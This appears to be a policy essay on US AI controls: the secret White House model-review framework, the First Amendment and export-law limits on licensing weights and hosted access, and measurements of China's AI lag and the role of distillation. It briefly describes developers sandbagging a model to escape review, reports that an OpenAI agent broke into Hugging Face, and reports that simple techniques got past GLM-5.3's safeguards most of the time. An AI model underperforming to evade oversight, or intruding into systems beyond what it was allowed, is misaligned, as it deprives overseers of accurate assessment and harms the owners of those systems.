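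NSDD-189 is therefore an awkward precedent for people who want more secrecy. It named classification as the proper tool partly to stop officials from using vaguer ones, such as pressure on a conference organiser. It also applied only to research that scientists ordinarily publish and share, not to proprietary research. In 1985 the research it covered included a good deal of advanced computer science. Much of today's frontier AI research is done by companies that fund it themselves and choose not to publish it, so NSDD-189 doesn't protect that research or give the government a way to classify it.

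### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The Trump administration has not publicly tried to classify private AI research. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. That is much less than Arnold or Aschenbrenner wanted, since the government would help companies rather than set security rules for them.

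The administration has kept much more of its own testing secret. The cyber benchmark and threshold under Executive Order 14409, signed three days before the memorandum, are classified. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether a model still in development will be covered and can help officials choose the trusted partners who get early access. Because the voluntary 30-day review comes before the partners' access, the public may wait longer.

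The order did not classify the framework for these reviews. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and that officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August but would not disclose its contents. On 4 August they showed it to invited companies. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), attendees could not scan or photograph it, so companies have had to rely largely on memory.

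Most of what the public knows about the August version comes from people who were briefed on it. A covered model had to have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) found no clear definition of either. One person told Axios the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

Officials asked to receive models as close to launch as possible. During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a company's staff might lose some access to their own model while officials examined it.

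For up to 30 days, a laboratory would work under a mild version of the rules that Aschenbrenner wanted to apply all the time. This protection against theft would start very late, because a model that is nearly ready for launch has already spent weeks or months on the developer's ordinary systems. The review may also attract attackers by gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems, a risk the Congressional Research Service warns about.

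The framework also had no process for telling the public about incidents that a model causes before its release. Axios reports that calls for such a process grew after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

### Do secret criteria favour large companies?

In September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked President Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of it. But it argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and may entrench those companies' models.

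If a startup expects to finish a powerful model in March but doesn't know how the government defines a covered model, it can't tell customers whether to expect the launch in March or April. A larger competitor that attended the briefing can plan for the review. Nolan reports another worry, that customers will choose closed models from the big laboratories because these seem "government-approved".

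Secrecy could also defeat the purpose of a voluntary review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework ‘close hold’ fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that companies outside the briefing won't volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. Large companies face a similar problem because, as a critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* points out, most laboratory staff lack security clearances and so may not be able to see the classified details of a system that judges their work.

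The government has said little publicly in reply. A White House official told Axios that the administration was consulting "many more" companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that it had no plan to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) partly supports the first point, reporting that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August briefing. But that doesn't help companies that officials didn't invite or that don't exist yet. The second point isn't a reason for secrecy, and the White House did not respond when Semafor asked for one.

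The harm to smaller companies is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how large it is. Most of them don't have a model near the frontier, so the review may never apply to them. Nolan notes that exclusion could even help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles before release.

A Semafor columnist defends secrecy better than the White House has, while conceding that a secret process does not inspire confidence. The columnist argues that the review gives the government early knowledge of new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defence, and that the government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

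There is also a good case for hiding the test questions. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly and so escape the review, and questions based on real software flaws could help attackers before anyone had fixed them. But neither reason justifies hiding which officials conduct the review, how a company applies, or what it can do if it disagrees with the result.

Secret procedures also make favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but deny it to the Democratic National Committee. Outsiders currently have no published criteria for checking such a decision. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court.

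Attempts to get the framework released have achieved little. In August, a group of senators asked for the government's standards for restricting models, requesting an unclassified answer within 30 days and a classified annex if necessary (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government produced 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of substance blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early October, two Democratic senators asked how much industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

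The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the NSA's standard for AI models. It warns that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The assessment would take time and money, but federal agencies would still make the final decision and the benchmark could stay classified.

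## What American law allows

Courts can block a control on AI for two main reasons. The control may violate the Constitution, most likely the First Amendment's protection of speech, or Congress may never have given the agency imposing it the power to do so. Licensing chip exports is fairly safe on both counts, because a chip isn't speech and Congress has clearly authorised controls on exported goods. The law is much less settled when the government tries to stop someone from publishing a paper, posting a file or answering a foreigner's question.

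### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech in advance, instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and a general appeal to national security isn't enough.

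The Pentagon Papers were already classified, but the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspaper from printing them. If Congress let an agency classify private AI research, the agency would likewise have to enforce its decision in court against a researcher who published anyway, and a judge would then examine the danger.

Mark and Scher call a ban on publishing research a classic prior restraint. To defend one, officials would need hard evidence about the particular research. They had such evidence for nuclear weapons, but they would struggle to show that a more efficient training method is certain to cause immediate harm. They are more likely to fear that a rival will use it to build a dangerous model a year or two later.

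A licensing system is an *administrative* prior restraint. It allows the speech once an official approves it, much as a city requires a permit for a parade. Courts are more willing to accept this if the system has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- prompt decisions
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Mark and Scher think a system for approving model releases or hosted access could meet these conditions. The June 2026 order to Anthropic would have had difficulty meeting them. Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless", and it required the company to seek permission before the government had publicly justified the restriction. These defects matter under the First Amendment only if access to a model counts as protected speech.

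The outcome would also depend on what the licensing agency examines. If it checks whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon, a court may find that the agency is regulating the content of speech. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is a harder test than it would face for a rule that doesn't depend on content.

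Mark and Scher see some support for regulators in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court allowed the government to stop an organisation from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Courts may therefore accept some uncertainty about future harm. But the speakers in that case wanted to work directly with known terrorist groups. A developer who publishes a model for everyone has a better argument that the government is restricting ordinary public speech.

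### Encryption code and a hydrogen bomb

The closest precedent for software is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export law then treated strong encryption as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish the program's source code, the version that programmers write and read. He sued in 1995.

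The trial judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. It found that the system gave officials too much discretion and applicants no adequate way to seek review in court.

The panel's decision never became binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before they could. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question. It remains unclear whether a licensing system with better safeguards would have survived, or how much protection the law gives software that people mainly run rather than read.

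The best precedent for secrecy is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, and concluded that wrongly allowing publication could be catastrophic. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically let the government seek an injunction, whereas no such statute had covered the Pentagon Papers.

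The magazine appealed, but about six months later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether Warren was right, and the magazine printed its article.

An AI case would be harder for the government because no statute makes AI research secret from its creation, as one does for nuclear weapons data, and because AI's dangers are less certain than a hydrogen bomb's were in 1979. *The Progressive* doesn't settle how a court should treat a less certain danger, or whether the nuclear secrecy law is constitutional when applied to a private person's ideas.

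Later cases also ended or stalled on procedural questions. The Second Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court in New York, dismissed a challenge to arms-export licensing because the rules did not cover the speech that the challenger, Stagg, described. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex., 2023), a dispute about files for printing guns, the government argued that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files. An agency can sometimes avoid a damaging precedent by changing its rules, which leaves its opponents without a clear answer.

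### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because engineers don't discuss billions of parameters one by one and nobody learns an idea by reading them. On their view, weights determine how a machine responds to an input and so resemble object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Mark and Scher say the *Bernstein* panel declined to treat object code as speech.

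Software has been compared to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive even though its lift shafts and foundations are functional. A city can regulate the foundations without censoring the architect, and by this analogy the government can regulate what software does without censoring what it expresses.

The comparison is weaker for a language model because its function is to produce language. A developer might argue that regulating the weights is more like regulating a printing press than a lift shaft. People who use a model to write an essay have speech rights, and readers have a right to receive the essay. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model, even though the model itself has no rights. Researchers can also learn from published weights by testing and modifying them, so posting them may communicate something to other scientists.

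The government might still be able to restrict the publication of model weights, even if they are partly speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs as partly expressive but upheld an order against posting it online, reasoning that the law was aimed at what the program did. A court could take the same approach to weights, accepting that they have some protection but allowing a narrow restriction on a model that can break into hospital networks. This seems more likely than a ruling that weights are either fully protected or not speech at all.

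Training algorithms have a stronger claim to legal protection because people write them in languages such as Python, explain them in papers and teach them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them, though perhaps less strongly when a company developed them for commercial use. A government would therefore find it easier to defend a limit on releasing a dangerous model than a ban on explaining how to train it.

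### Why published material escapes export rules

A developer can post weights online without an export licence because export rules exclude publicly available technology and software. The practical reason, according to Just Security, is that controlling widely available information would be futile and would interfere with research and public debate. Harvard Law Review adds that the exclusion reflects First Amendment values. The exclusion also saves the Commerce Department from defending many prior restraints in court.

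But the exclusion is a regulation, which Commerce can change. In 2020, Commerce kept controls on certain gun-making files even when someone posts them on the internet. It could try the same with model weights above a danger threshold, though developers would have a much better free-speech case than a company that wants to export chips.

The exclusion is less useful for hosted models. Harvard Law Review considers it a plausible defence for Anthropic because the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, but Anthropic's customers received the model's answers, not the model itself. The answers may not qualify either. Just Security points out that a reply to one user is not a publication, and that a model can combine public facts into controlled information that nobody has published.

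### Does hosted access count as an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and "technology", which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. To require a license for hosted access under this law, Commerce has to identify the controlled technology and show that the user's access counts as an export of it.

The law is clearest on transfers of model weights. An engineer who sends them to Canada has exported them, and a laboratory that gives them to a foreign employee in California has probably made a deemed export. But someone in Canada who uses a hosted model never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. BIS had earlier advised that using software remotely through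 cloud computing was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that this advice was still on the agency's website when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models.

Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's capability through distillation, so access amounts to a partial transfer. Harvard Law Review answers with another analogy to object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation can be much more valuable to a rival than reverse engineering, but that is a better reason to change the law than to stretch the meaning of "release".

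The government's general argument is stronger than this narrow one. As Loveless sets it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That may show why Commerce should care about the model, but it doesn't establish that using it remotely counts as exporting it.

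Commerce has a stronger legal basis for controlling a model's individual answers, because an answer can cross the border, as when a model sends a user abroad working code for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein thinks the code could be "technology" if the user needs it to develop or use another controlled item. An article in Just Security argues that the model's developer would be the exporter and could face civil liability even if the user had tricked the model.

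This theory supports blocking dangerous answers more clearly than blocking all access. A Canadian firm that uses Fable 5 to summarise contracts receives no attack code. To justify a full block, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate such uses from dangerous ones, a point on which the company and the government disagreed.

The military-intelligence rule that Commerce also cited applies to countries such as China and Russia, so it might justify refusing access to a Chinese intelligence agency. Mayer Brown calls the rule's use against every foreign person unprecedented.

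Other statutes are imperfect solutions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict transactions with foreigners, and the Treasury has used it to limit some cloud services to Russia. But the Act's Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers. The Defense Production Act lets the government secure supplies for national defence, but Mark and Scher think it is a poor basis for keeping models off the market.

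### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear permission from Congress before they let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject an EPA rule that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher argue that AI licensing is also a major question, citing more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. They conclude that Congress must explicitly authorise any system to restrict open weights or hosted access, or to classify private AI research.

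Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points to a more recent precedent, the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The doctrine was central to that case, so a broad phrase in a trade statute is a risky basis for a new system of AI licensing.

Commerce could argue that a temporary letter about two models is not a major question. That argument is reasonable for one emergency order but gets weaker if Commerce keeps issuing such orders. Commerce could also argue that courts should give the president more room on national security, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh has suggested. The tariff ruling somewhat weakens that argument, since presidents also claim wide powers over foreign trade.

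A company that challenges an export control in court may have to show that the Commerce Department clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that the company has the better reading of the statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. But it based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that Act's rules for court review.

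### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce the power to issue the order, and also relied on the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine. According to Rasser, it told the court that losing access was threatening its business.

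Commerce lifted the last restrictions a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce had kept the right to reimpose them.

Two other rulings came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the supply-chain label. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

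Neither ruling decides whether hosted access is an export. Lin's ruling would help a developer that could prove Commerce had restricted its model in retaliation for criticism. The appeals court's decision shows that judges may still defer to security concerns, but it was about what the Pentagon could use, and the government usually has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to tell a company which other customers it may serve.

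Congress could settle much of the statutory dispute. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but the bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover hosted access. It is fair evidence but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

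A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Its sponsors said current controls cover chip sales but don't adequately address remote computing, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports would give Commerce more information but no new power to license a model.

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent review agency with a narrow emergency power. The agency could temporarily restrict a model after a 72-hour review, but would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. Developers could go to court, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. These limits closely match the safeguards courts expect from an administrative prior restraint.

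The November 2026 rule on remote computing is legally safer for new chip sales because it licenses the shipment of the hardware, which is plainly an export. Commerce has a weaker legal case for regulating a data centre that already owns its chips and later rents them out, since the rental may not send a controlled item anywhere.

### Legal exposure, from lowest to highest

| Measure | Main legal risk | Could Congress remove it? |
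|---|---|---|
| **Licensing chip exports** | Disputes over rentals that begin after delivery | Yes |
| **Classifying work the government owns or controls** | Reaching beyond the contract into a company's own research | Partly |
| **Licensing transfers of unpublished weights** | Disputes over what counts as controlled technology | Yes |
| **Licensing publication of weights** | The First Amendment, and the lack of clear authority for a broad system | Only the second |
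| **Licensing hosted access** | Commerce may have no power to do it; users' speech rights are a further risk | Mostly |
| **Classifying private AI research** | No general statute, and a ban on publication is a classic prior restraint | Only the lack of a statute |

Under current law, requiring a licence for hosted access is legally riskier than requiring one for publishing weights, though the two are close. A court could reject the hosted-access requirement on the statute's text alone, without deciding whether a model is speech. Commerce has a better claim that publishing weights is an export, because someone who posts them does send the file abroad, but publication has stronger constitutional protection. If Congress passed a clear law with good safeguards, hosted access would probably become the safer of the two to regulate.

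Classification appears in two places because its legality depends heavily on who controls the research. A laboratory can refuse a secret defence contract, and if it accepts one, it agrees to the restrictions. A university researcher who discovers a training method independently has made no such agreement, and the government would have to justify silencing them even under a new statute.

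## How far controls slow a rival

Even a lawful control may do little to slow a rival. The most direct test is how long China's models take to match American ones. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put this lag between four and eight months. There is no clear sign that it has grown since the United States began restricting advanced chips in October 2022. The lag might have been even shorter without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed.

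### Measuring the lag

Developers' own test results are a poor guide to how far behind a rival is. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 Pro model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some of the questions were not public, so a developer could not easily train for them.

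CAISI treats models like students who sit the same exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then plots ability against release date. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines, which CAISI puts at roughly eight months.

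On the same scale, that time corresponds to a gap of 460 points, with V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came somewhat closer two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, a lag of four months.

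The longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. In its data for 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The record starts after the first chip controls, so it can't show whether the controls changed the gap.

All these comparisons use released models, but American developers often have stronger ones they have not released, so China's actual lag is longer than the published figures. Release policy can also distort the figures, because if officials persuade an American company to delay a model by a month, the measured lag falls by a month without any improvement in China.

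### Why some measures show near parity

Press reports often give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

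These percentages are differences in test scores, and they depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points on a mathematics competition, 97% to 100%. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, it trailed by 34 points, 44% to 78%. Good models all get similar scores on an easy test, so the average gap shrinks as models master the older tests, even if the lag in months stays the same.

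The strongest claim of parity followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) on Arena, where people compare models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

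Kimi K3 did much worse on harder cyber tasks. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to use a flaw to run any code it liked on the victim's machine, which is an attacker's main goal, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

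Both sets of results can be right, because Moonshot had nearly closed the gap on work that ordinary customers notice, but not on long technical tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* that the model's unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. That would make it a good model that arrived when the trend predicted.

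### Open and closed models

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January 2026. Epoch also finds that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take seven months. The most likely explanation for the difference is that closed models improved unusually fast in 2026, so a follower only four months behind could still have a large capability gap to close.

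American companies release open models that are weaker than the closed models they sell. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open gpt-oss-120b and its closed GPT-5 within two days of each other, and Epoch scores them at about 140 and 150. Chip controls can't explain that gap, because one company with the same access to chips made both models. The gap between open and closed models is therefore an unreliable measure of China's lag, though people often use it as one because many of the best open models are Chinese.

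The gap between open and closed models matters most in cyber skills, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. UK AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to five months on narrow cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that this result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the bigger jumps made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

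In September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provided much of the answer to how far controls slow a rival. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., Anthropic, 2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

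Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the Chinese model GLM-5.3 where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate gives little support to the idea that the lag has shrunk below six months, so the conclusion is more defensible if the committees mean that a lag of this length is no longer safe.

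| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
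| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |

### Who has the computing power

Chip controls are meant to lengthen the lag by limiting China's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The data covered only 10% to 20% of global capacity. Machines were counted by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that served a Chinese company did not count towards China's share.

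Other estimates of the gap are higher. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing power was probably ten to a hundred times greater. For single training runs, Epoch estimates 4.2 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about 16 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

China makes some of its own AI chips, mostly designed by Huawei. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Both figures are small next to the millions of chips that Nvidia sells each year, and a 910C is slower than an H200.

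Output figures can also overstate what China can make for itself. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million processor dies for Huawei, which ordered them through front companies. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and each 910C uses two. Some of Huawei's output may therefore have come from a stockpile it can't replace.

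Smuggling adds substantially to China's supply of AI chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for nearly 70 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek reported using to train V3. A commentary from December 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in China at $10 billion. At an assumed $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be roughly 250,000 to 330,000 chips. The ranges are wide because people outside the trade can observe little of it.

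Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If computing power sets Moonshot's pace, the company may get about half of its computing power from abroad.

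Beijing has also limited the supply. In January 2026, after Washington agreed to license the H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told not to let the chip in, and that the government had told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. The government seems to have wanted enough H200s to keep Chinese laboratories competitive, but not so many that Huawei lost its customers.

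If Beijing turns away chips that Washington is willing to sell, part of China's chip shortage, and part of the resulting lag, comes from Beijing's own choice. That makes the effect of the American controls harder to judge.

### From computing power to months

A simple model shows how a shortage of chips turns into a delay. Suppose an American laboratory reaches some capability today, and a Chinese rival has 1/R of its computing power. Better methods cut the computing needed for that capability g-fold each year, while the rival's computing grows k-fold. After t years, the amount needed has fallen by a factor of g^t and the rival's supply has risen by a factor of k^t. The rival catches up when g^t × k^t = R, which gives:

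lag in years = ln R / (ln g + ln k)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. With R = 10 and g = 6, the lag is about 15 months if the rival's computing doesn't grow, and about 10 months if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Rival's share of the leader's computing | Lag if its computing doesn't grow | Lag if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
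|---|---|---|
| **1/3** | 7 months | 5 months |
| **1/5** | 11 months | 7 months |
| **1/10** | 15 months | 10 months |
| **1/20** | 20 months | 13 months |

Even harsh controls delay a rival by only months, because the lag depends on the logarithm of R. Halving a growing rival's computing power adds about three months to the lag, whether the rival started with a third of the leader's computing power or a tenth.

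Controls can do more by slowing the rival's growth. Suppose China starts with a tenth of American computing and adds nothing for a year, while American computing grows 2.5-fold. China then has only a twenty-fifth as much as America. If its computing still doesn't grow, China will take almost 22 months to match what American laboratories achieve at the end of that year. This is one reason controls can take years to show their full effect. Another is that companies can keep using chips they bought earlier.

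The model assumes that the rival learns of better methods at once and uses them equally well, that both sides devote the same share of their computing to training, and that the rival has no access to the leader's AI model. The lag would be longer if the rival learned more slowly or had to spend more of its small supply of chips on serving customers. The result is also sensitive to g. With Aschenbrenner's estimate of 3.2-fold a year, the two lags in the example would rise from 15 and 10 months to about 24 and 13.

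With a ratio of five to one and growth of 2.5-fold, the model gives a lag of seven months, the same as Epoch's average. The exact match is partly luck because the inputs are all imprecise, but the result means that a short measured lag is compatible with a severe chip shortage.

### How much distillation explains

The last of those assumptions does not hold if a Chinese laboratory uses distillation, which means training on an American model's answers. If distillation halves the computing the laboratory needs, it shortens the modeled lag by about three months, as much as doubling the laboratory's supply of chips would.

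There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories distill American models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a memo to Congress. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

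These reports are much better evidence of what the companies did than of how much it helped them. The committees conclude that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a US official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that distillation doesn't come close to explaining all of Kimi K3.

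The number of exchanges seems to explain little about how good a rival's models are. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, but few people would call MiniMax's models far better than DeepSeek's. A small number of well-chosen questions may help a rival more than millions of ordinary ones, and Anthropic can count only the exchanges from accounts it caught.

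Kimi K3's cyber skills are a more useful clue to whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's public models. A laboratory that did so would learn a lot about ordinary coding but, because of the models' classifiers, much less about breaking into systems. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it was strong at coding and weak at attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also presents the cyber results as support for the distillation allegations. But Moonshot may just have done less training on cyber tasks.

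GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation, because it could build complete attacks and Z.ai produced it while Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Z.ai might have gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, or general coding skill copied from other models might have carried over to building attacks. If neither happened, Z.ai's researchers did much of the work themselves.

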